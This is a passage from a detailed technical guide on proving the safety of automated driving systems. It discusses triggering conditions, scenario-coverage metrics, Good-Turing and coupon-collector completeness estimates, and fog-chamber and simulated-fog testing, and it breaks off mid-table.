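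A detector's average rate of missed frames does not capture this, because at ten frames a second, 20 missed frames out of 150 might be harmless or might cause a crash, depending on when they occur. The limit on total interruption is cautious, since scattered misses usually do less damage than one long gap, but developers can turn it into a performance target for the detector. The arithmetic holds only for this manoeuvre and this driving policy. Developers still have to use the other methods and tests to find out which weather produces two-second gaps.

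### The highway chauffeur

The most detailed public example of the whole analysis is *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It applies the standard's 2019 forerunner to a generic "highway chauffeur", a level 3 system that drives by itself on divided highways but expects the driver to take over on request. The system has cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps. The study included no simulation or testing.

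Becker and colleagues mainly used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the commands a controller can give and identifies when each would be unsafe. The automated chauffeur had three commands, which were to adjust the position in the lane, change lanes and ask the driver to take over. For the takeover request, the driver may be attentive, inattentive or in an unknown state, and the car may be well within its operational design domain, approaching its limit or at the limit. They applied six guide words to each of the resulting nine situations. They also treated the driver as a second controller, with commands such as steering and braking.

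From the unsafe commands they derived four hazards:

- the car leaves its lane or the road;
- it changes into an occupied or obstructed space;
- it fails to complete a lane change and ends up between lanes;
- it interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

They then looked for causes and listed 81 triggering events, the forerunner's term for triggering conditions. Of these, 22 concern the driver and the controls, such as a driver who is asleep when the system hands back control. The other 59 concern technical limits, and more than half of those (35) lie in the algorithms that interpret the data or plan the path. The camera accounts for 10, radar for 6, positioning and maps for 4, and the system as a whole for the remaining 4.

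Becker and colleagues also proposed 126 countermeasures. Some of the pairs are:

| Triggering event | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Weather or low light reduces what the camera can see | The camera must operate in all weather, including fog |
| Reflections or shadows hide lane markings or vehicles | Lane detection must keep working when the light changes suddenly, down to a minimum level |
| The car follows a swerving vehicle because the lane markings are unclear | Check that vehicle's path against landmarks |
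| The camera cannot detect black ice or wind | Compare the planned path with the path the car actually takes |

The last two are real remedies because an engineer could build them. The first is only a requirement that the problem not exist. The second becomes a usable requirement once someone specifies the minimum light level, but the study does not set this or most other limits because it describes no particular product.

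Handing control to the driver does little about sudden glare either. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate that a driver needs 10 to 15 seconds to take over. A car at 108 km/h travels 300 to 450 metres in that time.

The study covered only steering at constant speed, so none of its four hazards is a failure to brake for a person. A pedestrian appears only as someone the car might hit after leaving its lane. STPA is good at finding unsafe interactions between the car, its other systems and the driver, which a guide-word analysis of the camera would not reveal. But STPA does not cover optics, so the team had to supply the environmental causes itself, using crash records.

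### What crash records and fleet logs add

Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables in 41 groups as prompts for brainstorming. They drew on the 2019 document, an earlier catalogue of driving conditions and the coding manuals of the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US database of fatal crashes. The crash codes were most useful for identifying strange behaviour by other people. The swerving lead vehicle and the severe crosswind came from these codes, which also include people in dark clothing and cyclists without lights.

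Such records describe conditions that have already killed people, so nobody has to imagine them. However, almost all of the records concern human drivers. A bright streak that a vision system misclassifies as a lane marking may never have fooled a person, in which case it would not appear in the database. The records also omit minor crashes and near misses, and they do not distinguish limited-access highways from others, so Becker and colleagues could not match them exactly to the chauffeur's operating conditions.

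Logs from a company's own fleet can fill some of these gaps because they come from the actual sensors. Engineers can search them for hard braking, for takeovers by a safety driver, or for moments when camera and lidar disagree. But these searches only find failures that leave such signs in the log. If every sensor misses a pedestrian who stays on the kerb, the street looks empty in the log and the searches don't find the failure.

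### Letting data suggest new conditions

One objection to all these methods is that analysts can list only what they can imagine. Guide words and crash codes help them think of more conditions, but an analyst still has to connect those prompts to a possible failure. Adee and colleagues tried to use data to find what was missing. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) applied the full method to a car with four roof-mounted lidars and a neural network that detected other cars.

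The method starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers helped gather the knowledge for it. In the diagram, weather affects the road surface and the light, which in turn affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (another object in the way) and truncation (part of the car outside the field of view) can each cause a missed car. Adee then estimated the probabilities from labelled recordings, mostly from European highways, and mapped the miss rate around the vehicle in cells of 20 by 10 metres.

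Heavily occluded cars were much easier to miss than fully visible ones. Rain made only a slight difference, which Adee attributes to the light rain in the recordings. There were too few truncated cars to decide whether truncation mattered.

To find new conditions, Adee fitted the network to 80% of the data and searched the remaining 20% for scenes that were improbable under the network at a 5% significance level. Experts then inspected these scenes. For missed cars, they attributed 29 scenes to chance and saw a possible new condition in more than 30 others. Their suggestions included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions, cars loaded on a trailer and labelling errors.

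A test at the 5% level can flag up to one scene in 20 even if the network is complete, so the flags by themselves prove little. The better evidence came when Adee added a suggested condition to the network and counted again. With traffic density included, the number of improbable scenes fell by about 25% for missed cars and 50% for occlusion, and the experts accepted it. When Adee added vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving), the number rose by 29%, and they rejected it. The type of road brought a drop of only 4%. The experts called this inconclusive, because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and 863 from towns. (Elsewhere Adee puts the labelled data at roughly 20,000 instances, so the size of the sample is unclear.)

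The new condition also changed an old result. Dense traffic affects both how many cars are hidden and how many the detector misses, so a simple comparison mixes the two effects. In one cell of the map, the miss rate for heavily occluded cars was 79% before Adee corrected for traffic and 95% after. With an illustrative threshold of 80%, the uncorrected figure would have passed.

This partly answers the objection. The experts did not have to think of traffic density in advance; they only had to recognise it in a few dozen scenes. But they could recognise only what the recordings contained, and the network's weather categories (cloudy, sunny, rainy, clear and undefined) did not include fog. The method also cannot count a missed car that nobody labelled. It works best for conditions that are common enough to record but that the experts overlooked, whereas fog at night is rare and well known.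 Adee's published maps also show one condition at a time, so they do not rank combinations such as rain with reflections, although such a network could in principle be used to calculate them.

### Judging a finished list

The length of a list is a poor guide to its quality, because analysts can lengthen it by splitting entries. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance on the right level of detail. Examples in the 2019 document range from general ones, such as "special road conditions" that cause false radar echoes, to specific ones, such as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. Becker and colleagues' own entry on poorly visible lane markings could be split into four or more, including one for the change from asphalt to concrete. A reviewer learns more by picking an entry and tracing the chain from it to a hazard. In the chauffeur study, four entries in the main tables refer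 to a hazard H6, although the final hazard list ends at H4. This looks like a harmless leftover from an earlier draft, but in a real safety case a reviewer could not trace such an entry to a listed hazard.

The analysis needs to state how long each error in the chain lasts. Several chauffeur entries mention a delay before an algorithm corrects itself, but none gives its length. Becker and colleagues suggest, as an example of a tolerance, letting an algorithm's confidence stay below its threshold for one second before the system begins to hand over. In the braking example above, one such second would be harmless, but two at bad moments could cause a collision.

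Combinations of variables are harder to analyse, because 210 variables form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million triples. Many are impossible or irrelevant, but the rest are still too many to check one by one. In an appendix, Becker and colleagues took a step towards solving this by marking which variables could cause each event directly and which would make it harder to handle. For instance, snow can cover lane markings, and a curve or a narrow lane makes their loss harder to handle.

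The causal chain helps to choose among the remaining combinations of conditions. Some conditions act on the same link in the chain. For example, low sun and a wet surface both reduce contrast in the image. Others act on different links at the same time, as when fog delays detection and a wet road lengthens braking. If a list contains fog, rain, glare and darkness but none of these pairs, whoever compiled it probably considered each condition only on its own.

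A reviewer should also look for entries that came from incidents. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" because of experience with real malfunctions, and the Tempe crash shows that people can die before such lessons are learned. The operation-phase clause of ISO 21448 includes a process for evaluating and resolving problems that appear after release, and its results should be added to the list. If a company's fleet has driven for a year and the list has not changed, either the first analysis was extraordinarily good or nobody is updating the list. The latter seems more likely, since the experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to find all the unknown hazardous scenarios.

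## Arguing that the set of test scenarios is complete enough

Developers can never finish the list of dangerous conditions, but at some point they have to decide that it is long enough to test against. The usual word for this is coverage, the extent to which the scenarios they have tested or analysed represent those the system can meet. A taxi company that reports 95% coverage could be making any of three claims:

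- its description of the ODD includes every condition that matters, such as fog, glare and wet roads;
- its tests sample the combinations of those conditions, such as fog on a wet road at night;
- its catalogue is not missing any important kind of scenario.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can describe fog in great detail but never test it together with oncoming headlights. It can also test every pair of conditions on its list without having thought to include a person on a skateboard.

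### Describing the conditions

The 2023 standard ISO 34503 gives developers a taxonomy for describing an ODD. Its three main branches are scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). ISO 34504, from 2024, supplies matching tags for labelling scenarios. A shared taxonomy makes omissions easier to spot. For example, a reviewer can ask why a company specified rainfall but not visibility.

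The six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving, organises the contents of a scenario. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted model of its kind. The right-hand column below applies the six layers to the taxi.

| Layer | Contents | The taxi's foggy street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road geometry | A gentle bend |
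| 2 | Road furniture and rules | A street lamp and a 50 km/h limit |
| 3 | Temporary modifications | Roadworks that push pedestrians off the pavement |
| 4 | Moving objects | A pedestrian in dark clothes and an oncoming car |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Fog at night, with visibility of 50 metres |
| 6 | Digital information | A map that marks the crossing |

Because the layers are separate, an engineer can change only the weather and keep the same street and pedestrian. But an ODD describes where a vehicle may drive, and Shinde and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what the vehicle must be able to do there. They list 21 behaviours for motorways, city streets and freight hubs, and combine each with ODD conditions to create families of tests. For example, a lane change requires a larger gap in fog than in clear air. They present the list as an illustration rather than a complete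 set.

The layers also describe the world, not the image that reaches the sensor. Fog is in layer 5 and dark clothing in layer 4, but the camera fails because of the low contrast they produce together. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) warns that a shared database of images and vehicle trajectories may leave out the factors that cause a vehicle to misread its surroundings. The carmakers therefore start from the physics of each sensor. For cameras, they model images that are partly cut off, low in contrast or overexposed. Fog belongs under low contrast and low sun under overexposure. Such a list can be nearly complete, because light can be disrupted on its way to a sensor in only a limited number of ways. The list does not cover how a trained network interprets the image.

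Even a perfect description of the ODD may not match the conditions the taxi encounters, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) leaves measuring how much of that domain the ODD covers to future research. A company could score 100% for coverage of an ODD that excludes fog, even though its taxis would still encounter fog.

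### Sampling the combinations

Suppose the company describes its ODD with ten factors, such as visibility, road surface and pedestrian clothing, and divides each into four levels. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to combine the levels of all ten factors, which is too many to test on a track and a great many even for simulation. Combinatorial coverage requires only that each combination of levels for any two factors appear in at least one test. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

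The justification for covering only pairs of conditions is that many failures need only one or two conditions, which experience with ordinary software supports fairly well. The tests can still miss a failure that needs three. Any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, so a set of 30 tests leaves out at least 34 of them. If the detector loses pedestrians only when dense fog, oncoming headlights and dark clothing coincide, the 30 tests may include each pair of these conditions but never all three. Covering all 7,680 three-way combinations takes at least 64 tests, and in practice considerably more. That is often practical in simulation, but the tests could still miss failures that need four conditions.

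Pair coverage also counts a combination as covered after a single test. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in fog on a wet road has an even chance of passing that test. The zero-failure bound still applies within each combination, so pair coverage can find failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. Herd and colleagues instead use a graded measure for each combination. They typically set the uncertainty of a pass-or-fail estimate at 2/(n + 2) after n observations, so it is 50% after two and 1% after 198. A table of these values shows a reviewer which combinations have hardly any evidence.

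De Gelder and colleagues measure something similar in recorded traffic. Their tag-based coverage metric checks whether the data contain at least n examples of each combination of tag and scenario category. Pairs with fewer examples are given partial credit, and the score is the average over all pairs. They applied the metric to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, there were 180 pairs. The score was 100% for n = 10, as even the rarest pair had 12 examples. It fell below 100% for n = 100 because some manoeuvres, such as merging into an occupied lane, are uncommon.

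All 18 tags describe the type, position, speed or manoeuvre of nearby vehicles. None describes weather or light, so the recordings could reach 100% without including any fog. De Gelder and colleagues were demonstrating a method and did not claim that the percentage covered these conditions, but a safety case that quoted only the percentage would mislead its readers.

### Looking for kinds of scenario that are missing

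Tags and factors can measure coverage only of things somebody has already named. Researchers estimate what is missing from the catalogue by looking for signs of it in the recordings.

One sign that a set of scenarios is incomplete is recorded driving time that fits no category. De Gelder and colleagues found that their ten categories accounted for about 75% of the time in the motorway recordings. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none doing anything the categories described. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) raised the figure to 100%. The check found a real gap, but 100% is easy to reach. As they note, two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also reach it.

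De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which requires the data and the scenarios to contain all the relevant details. A recording can cover every second of a drive and still lack the path of a relevant cyclist. They leave measuring completeness to future work. An earlier measure by de Gelder, from 2019, tracks the expected error in the estimated distribution of scenario parameters, such as the speed and gap of a car cutting in. That error shrinks as data accumulate but never reaches zero, so the measure cannot produce a score of 100%.

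#### The coupon collector

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for when to stop collecting data. They based it on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to own every player when some stickers are rarer than others. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker, and each scenario type to a player.

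The company first counts how often each known type of scenario occurs. It then adds an imaginary type and gives it a frequency, such as 1 in 10,000 scenarios. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The company then finds the number of draws that was enough for, say, 99% of the runs to finish. If it has recorded more scenarios than that and found no type outside its catalogue, it can conclude that any missing type is probably rarer than 1 in 10,000.

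Hauer and colleagues calculated that this takes 46,561 scenarios for an invented motorway with 45 known scenario types. A company with 50,000 recordings could therefore stop collecting, but it would need 512,982 to rule out types as rare as 1 in 100,000.

The rule is nearly equivalent to the zero-failure bound. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 divided by the frequency, which gives about 46,000 and 460,000. The 45 known types add almost nothing to these numbers because they are all much more common than the imaginary one. The published figure of 512,982 is 11% above the bound for no obvious reason, although two other traffic mixes in the same experiment come out at about 460,000. The rule therefore does not shorten the search. Somebody still has to choose the frequency below which a missing type no longer matters, and Hauer and colleagues concede that this is difficult to do in advance.

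They also assume that the recorded scenarios are independent and come from the places where the vehicle will drive. In their example, further driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. Similarly, a company could record half a million scenarios in a dry summer and still have no data on fog.

#### How the categories change the answer

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to real traffic data, again from highD. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes of up to nine vehicles into categories, and repeated this with catalogues of different sizes. The table gives the number of scenarios needed at 95% confidence.

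| Categories in use | To rule out a missing type of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of categories hardly affects how many scenes are required. Roßberg and colleagues saw a contradiction in the left-hand column, where the requirement rises ninefold. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because the requirement depends on the rarest category, whether known or imaginary. The network learned from 9,841 scenes, so a category with only one scene has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 10,000. Waiting for that category to appear takes about 29,500 scenes, which is probably why the requirement jumps when the catalogue grows to 128 categories. In the 2019 experiment, an invented city mix that included very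 rare known categories showed the same pattern.

By this rule, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough when the network sorts them into 64 categories, but only about a third of what is needed when it sorts them into 128. A company that wants to call its data complete in a safety argument therefore has an incentive to use fewer, broader categories, and Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for choosing the right number of categories.

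Their figures are approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations, while the method called for trillions. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. "1 in 1,000" therefore refers to the balanced data, not to scenes on a real motorway.

#### Good-Turing estimation

The coupon-collector rule requires a guess about how rare a missing type might be. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's, avoids this guess. It uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

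Suppose a type makes up a share p of all encounters. The chance that it is absent from n encounters and then turns up in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives the chance that the next encounter is of a new type:

chance of a new type = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

A type that appears exactly once in n + 1 encounters can appear at any of n + 1 positions, so the expected number of such types is n + 1 times the same sum. Dividing the number of types seen once by the number of encounters therefore estimates the chance that the next encounter is of a new type. The difference between n and n + 1 is negligible for large samples.

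If the taxi company has recorded 10,000 difficult encounters and 20 types appear exactly once, an estimated 20/10,000, or 0.2%, of further encounters would be of a type not yet in the catalogue. The next 10,000 would add at most about 20 new types on average. The count of 20 is subject to chance and could easily have been 11 or 29, so the true figure may differ from 0.2% by half or more.

Researchers have mostly tested the method on other kinds of data. *Forking* (2026) compares its estimates with the measured rate at which new continuations follow a given run of text. The estimates tracked how that rate changed with the amount of data, but were only 86% to 94% as high. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the estimator is most useful for rare items, and that practitioners estimating a whole distribution must choose among somewhat arbitrary variants. Neither problem would change the taxi's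 0.2% much.

Dependence between recorded encounters could completely change the estimated chance of meeting something new. Suppose a taxi meets a carnival procession on three successive streets and the company records three encounters. The procession no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate falls, although the company has learned about only one event. If the software recorded every encounter twice, no type would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero. The company therefore has to count independent units, such as separate events on separate days.

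The estimate also depends on how the categories are defined. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from types that nobody has seen to types with too few examples. It measures the share of operation that falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of observations. With a threshold of five observations and finely divided states, this share was about 95% both in data from wearable sensors that recognise human activities and in records of 275 hospital admissions. In a public set of activity data, adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement to the state definitions raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and the share rose too.

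The matching 95% is weaker evidence of a general property of machine learning in use than Pal and colleagues take it to be, because dividing the states more finely pushes the figure towards 100%. They also calculated it from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any state absent from the data, so their published percentages omit the unseen states that Good-Turing estimation is designed to account for. The useful finding is that the result depends strongly on the level of detail, so a company should report its own estimate at several levels.

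### Rare surprises and the heavy tail

A 0.2% limit on the chance of meeting a new type doesn't limit how much harm new types do. Suppose the taxi misses one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters of known types but misses half of the pedestrians in encounters of new types, because it never trained on them. New types then cause 0.2% × 0.5, or one miss per 1,000 encounters. That is 100 times the contribution of all the known types, and it equals the whole allowance for fog in the earlier example. Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each state by its risk, so that a fall counts for more than a walk, but nobody can assign such a weight to a type that nobody has seen.

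Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, based a general objection on this point. In a talk to a NASA workshop, he compared two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drive a billion miles in testing (Koopman, 2018).

A billion miles of test driving and fixing can make one vehicle safe and barely improve another, even if both start out meeting a surprise once every million miles. Suppose the first vehicle is subject to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test reveals each kind about ten times, and engineers can, with luck, fix them all. The second is subject to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1% of them, so after engineers have fixed every kind they saw, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

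A distribution like the second vehicle's has a heavy tail, meaning that it contains so many rare events that they matter in total, even though each is too rare to matter alone. The Japanese carmakers make a similar criticism of scenario databases. They argue that sorting recordings into categories does not solve the mileage problem, because the database's contents still depend on how far somebody drove.

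In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprise can consist entirely of ordinary things. A driverless taxi should stop and then drive on if a person is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, but it should stay stopped if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole. Combinatorial coverage would count both scenes as a person, a pole and a sign. Koopman also doubts that engineers can always fix the problems they find, and cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's taxis to stop for school buses.

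#### Is the tail really heavy?

The 2018 comparison proves that testing would be inadequate if traffic had a heavy tail, but it does not prove that traffic has one. Koopman's slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The later essay does not settle the matter, because it defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and then treats every mistake made without an equipment defect as an edge case, which no observation could contradict.

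Good-Turing estimation offers a partial test. In Koopman's comparison, two vehicles each record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The first vehicle's surprises come from 100 kinds, almost none of which would appear exactly once, while about 990 of the second vehicle's surprises would be the only one of their kind. A company can apply the same test to its own incident log. If most incidents resemble earlier ones, driving and fixing is probably working, but if most are unique, more of it will achieve little. The result depends on what counts as the same kind of incident, but the company has a natural definition: two incidents are of the same kind if one fix prevents both.

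That definition also suggests that engineers might shorten the tail by grouping odd scenes by cause. Thousands of them may share a few causes, such as low contrast or an object that changes class from frame to frame. Koopman accepted part of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which recommends generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. This approach should work best for optical failures, since fog, spray and smoke all reduce contrast. It is less promising for the stop sign on a pole, where the difficulty is interpreting the scene.

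In the essay, Koopman proposes that the vehicle ask a remote human for help. The safety argument must then show that the vehicle can recognise when it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases. If a pedestrian in fog leaves no trace in the image, nothing prompts the taxi to call for help.

### Limiting the claim to foreseeable scenarios

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly responded to the endless list of possible scenarios by limiting which ones developers must address. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, approved in 2021, requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for evaluating driving systems using scenarios, calls for developers to identify reasonably foreseeable risk factors. It suggests, as one possible test objective, that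 the system prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could.

ISO 34502 sorts risk factors into those that disturb perception, traffic and vehicle control, and builds critical scenarios by combining them. For motorway traffic, this gives 24 basic scenarios, according to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024). The scenarios cover only reasonable behaviour by other vehicles, which excludes U-turns and driving backwards. This gives a company a finite list to complete, but people do occasionally turn round on motorways, and completing the list does not show that a vehicle can respond to them safely.

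For the taxi, the standard has two larger gaps. It applies only to limited-access highways, and it covers only the general physical limits of sensors, leaving the limits of a machine-learning algorithm to other analyses, such as those under ISO 21448. A company could therefore complete its ISO 34502 catalogue without checking whether its network recognises a person on a skateboard. The standard does require developers to use it together with ISO 21448, and one annex describes constrained random testing as a way to find critical scenarios that nobody has listed.

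The term "reasonably foreseeable" has no numerical threshold. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) propose one in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They estimate how often a category of scenario occurs per hour and how its parameters vary. They then choose a rate and find the range of parameter values outside which scenarios occur only that often. Scenarios inside the range count as reasonably foreseeable. For example, if cars cut in twice an hour and the chosen rate is one per 10,000 hours, the range must include all but one in 20,000 cut-ins.

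This makes the term usable, but an event that is rare per hour of driving can be common across a fleet. In the earlier fog example, a taxi encounters a pedestrian in fog once per 100,000 hours of operation. At a threshold of one per 10,000 hours, all such encounters would count as unforeseeable. But a thousand taxis driving day and night would have about 88 of them a year. A company that has listed fog as a hazard can hardly call these encounters unforeseeable, so it would have to set the threshold for the whole fleet.

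De Gelder and Op den Camp judge preventability, as the regulation does, by simulating a skilled and attentive driver. Because their simulations include chance, each scenario has a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. In fog, the result depends heavily on the model driver's speed. In the earlier example, a taxi that first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres hits them from 50 km/h but stops in time from 40 km/h. The collision at 50 km/h counts as unpreventable if the model driver also keeps to that speed, but it counts against the taxi if the model driver slows down, as a careful person would.

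The limit is a reasonable way to decide what a developer should answer for, but it does not lower the residual risk. That risk includes collisions from scenarios nobody foresaw, and the developer still has to keep that risk within its acceptance criterion.

### Signs of a weak coverage claim

ISO 34505, published in Britain by BSI on 30 June 2025 as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, gives developers methods and criteria for evaluating test cases. BSI says these include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and coverage of the operational domain. A reviewer given a coverage figure can start by examining how the company chose its categories.

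Categories often follow what is easy to label. Software can extract a lane change from a drone recording automatically, and a weather service can supply the rainfall. There is no equally easy way to label the contrast between a coat and the fog behind it, or glare that covers only the left third of the image. If a catalogue has forty kinds of lane change and one entry for "poor visibility", its percentage mostly reflects lane changes. An "other" category is another warning sign, because unexpected scenarios can be filed under it without increasing the count of types.

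A more informative check compares the coverage figure with what the taxis meet on the road. Suppose the company's coverage rises from 80% to 95% over a year, but its taxis still meet 20 new types in every 10,000 difficult encounters. The added scenarios have then filled gaps in the company's table without anticipating what the taxis later meet. If the company had added the right scenarios, a growing share of difficult encounters would match a type already in the catalogue.

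The rate of surprises may stay flat only because the fleet has moved into a new city or engineers have become better at noticing incidents. Rates are comparable only for the same area and the same definition of a new type, so the company should set both before it starts to count. It also helps if the people who decide whether an incident is new are not the people who report the coverage.

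## Replacing dangerous tests with tracks, fog chambers and simulation

Testing whether a taxi stops for a pedestrian in fog is dangerous only because it combines a moving car, a person and fog. Developers make the test safe by removing or imitating at least one of them. They can use a dummy, park the car, simulate the fog, or run the software while a human drives.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
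|---|---|---|
| Closed track with a dummy | Speed, brakes and a real road surface | The variety of real people, and usually the fog |
| Fog or rain chamber | Real droplets, sensors and people | Speed, long distances and natural rain |
| Fog added to recorded images | Real streets and people | Any effect missing from the fog formula |
| Physics-based sensor simulation | The full cycle of detecting, braking and detecting again | Any physics nobody modelled |
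| Learned world model | The same cycle, with far more varied scenes | An explicit physical link between visibility and image |
| Shadow mode | Real weather, sensors and exposure | The effects of the software's own decisions |

### Tracks and weather chambers

On a closed track, the car can drive at full speed towards a dummy. This tests everything from detection to standstill, including braking on wet asphalt. The dummy is the weaker part of the test. Segonne and Duthon (2023) point out in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* that the draft ISO test for pedestrian emergency braking used one certified dummy, with no variation in size, clothing or colour, on one route in clear weather.

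Some test tracks can produce artificial rain. *Test Sites*, which describes measurements at the German test centre CARISSMA, lists targets 27 to 109 metres from the sensors on the centre's outdoor rain track. Fog is harder to produce outdoors because the wind carries it away, so most controlled fog tests take place in a chamber.

PAVIN, a 30-metre chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, can produce fog of a chosen visibility. Segonne and Duthon filmed pedestrians walking through a mock street there, in 100 combinations of person, clothing and baggage. This was safe because the camera didn't move. They ran a common detector, YOLOv3, on the daytime images and scored it from 0 to 1, where a high score requires both few missed people and few false detections. For people carrying nothing large enough to change their outline, the score was 0.74 in clear air and 0.64 at a visibility of 23 metres. At a visibility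 of 10 metres, it was below 0.1 for everyone.

Large objects, such as a cardboard box or an open umbrella, lowered the score by 35% even in clear air, more than the 23-metre fog did. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because the correct box included the object and a detector that outlined only the person could fail the 70% overlap requirement. Even so, a test with a single dummy cannot reveal this kind of variation. Segonne and Duthon found that about 15 randomly chosen pedestrians were enough to keep the score's typical variation below 10%. Using more frames helped much less, since keeping one frame in 20 hardly changed the scores.

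The chamber's length limits what its tests can show about a road. Contrast in fog depends on distance divided by visibility, so a person 18 metres away at a visibility of 23 metres loses as much contrast as one 39 metres away on the taxi's street, where visibility is 50 metres. But the person in the chamber appears more than twice as tall in the image and is easier to detect. The published comparison also leaves out the night recordings, although the taxi's problem is fog at night.

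For the influential *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic and colleagues used both a fog chamber and real roads. They reported that combining several kinds of sensor improved detection in fog, even though they had trained the system only on clear-weather data. They also proposed a simple model of how fog weakens lidar. Mohamed and Huang note in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) that this model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre chamber, so its accuracy at 100 metres needs separate evidence.

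Chamber results also apply only to the sensor tested. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) measured how well a radar and a lidar detected pedestrians in controlled rain and fog, and notes that a sensor must be tested again if its specifications change.

Artificial rain can differ from its nominal intensity and vary within a facility. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements in which a CARISSMA setting of 50 mm per hour delivered about 31, and a PAVIN setting of 175 delivered about 139. They also measured rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area of another facility. At the facility's "drizzle" setting, average rainfall along different paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour, which common hourly scales would class as moderate to heavy rain. The spray also contained too many small, slow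 drops.

To test whether this affected a sensor, they placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the results with recordings of the same set-up in real rain. On the two wettest of the five measured paths, the lidar response was near or below the bottom of the range for real rain. On the two outermost paths, the lidar received more points from the dummy than in real rain. Moving the dummy sideways by little more than a metre could therefore change the test from too hard to too easy. Their real-rain data stop at 20 mm per hour, while the published settings at Jtown, a Japanese track, start at 30 mm per hour.

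### Adding fog to recorded images

Software can add fog to an existing clear-weather recording, which supplies any number of streets and people at little cost. The usual method is Koschmieder's law, which mixes each pixel's original brightness with the brightness of the fog:

foggy brightness = t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, where t = e^(−3 × distance / visibility)

Segonne and Duthon tested the formula on the scenes from their chamber. They added computed fog of the same density to the clear images and ran the same detector. Its scores were 6% to 13% lower in computed fog than in chamber fog, although their abstract puts all differences below 10%. They suspect that the software misjudged the brightness of the fog. An error in this direction is safer than the opposite error because it makes the detector look worse than it is.

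At night, the formula errs in the other direction because it leaves out the light lost as the headlight beam travels out through the fog. In the earlier example, the pedestrian 30 metres away should have 3% of the brightness in a clear night recording, but the formula keeps 17%, which makes the pedestrian about six times too bright. The formula also omits the glare that the headlights create in the fog.

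In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated bad weather on roads around Beijing. They trained detectors on clear-weather data, then tested them on recordings made in real fog and on clear-weather recordings with simulated fog added. The table shows average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false detections.

| Sensor | Real fog | Simulated fog |
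|---|---|---|
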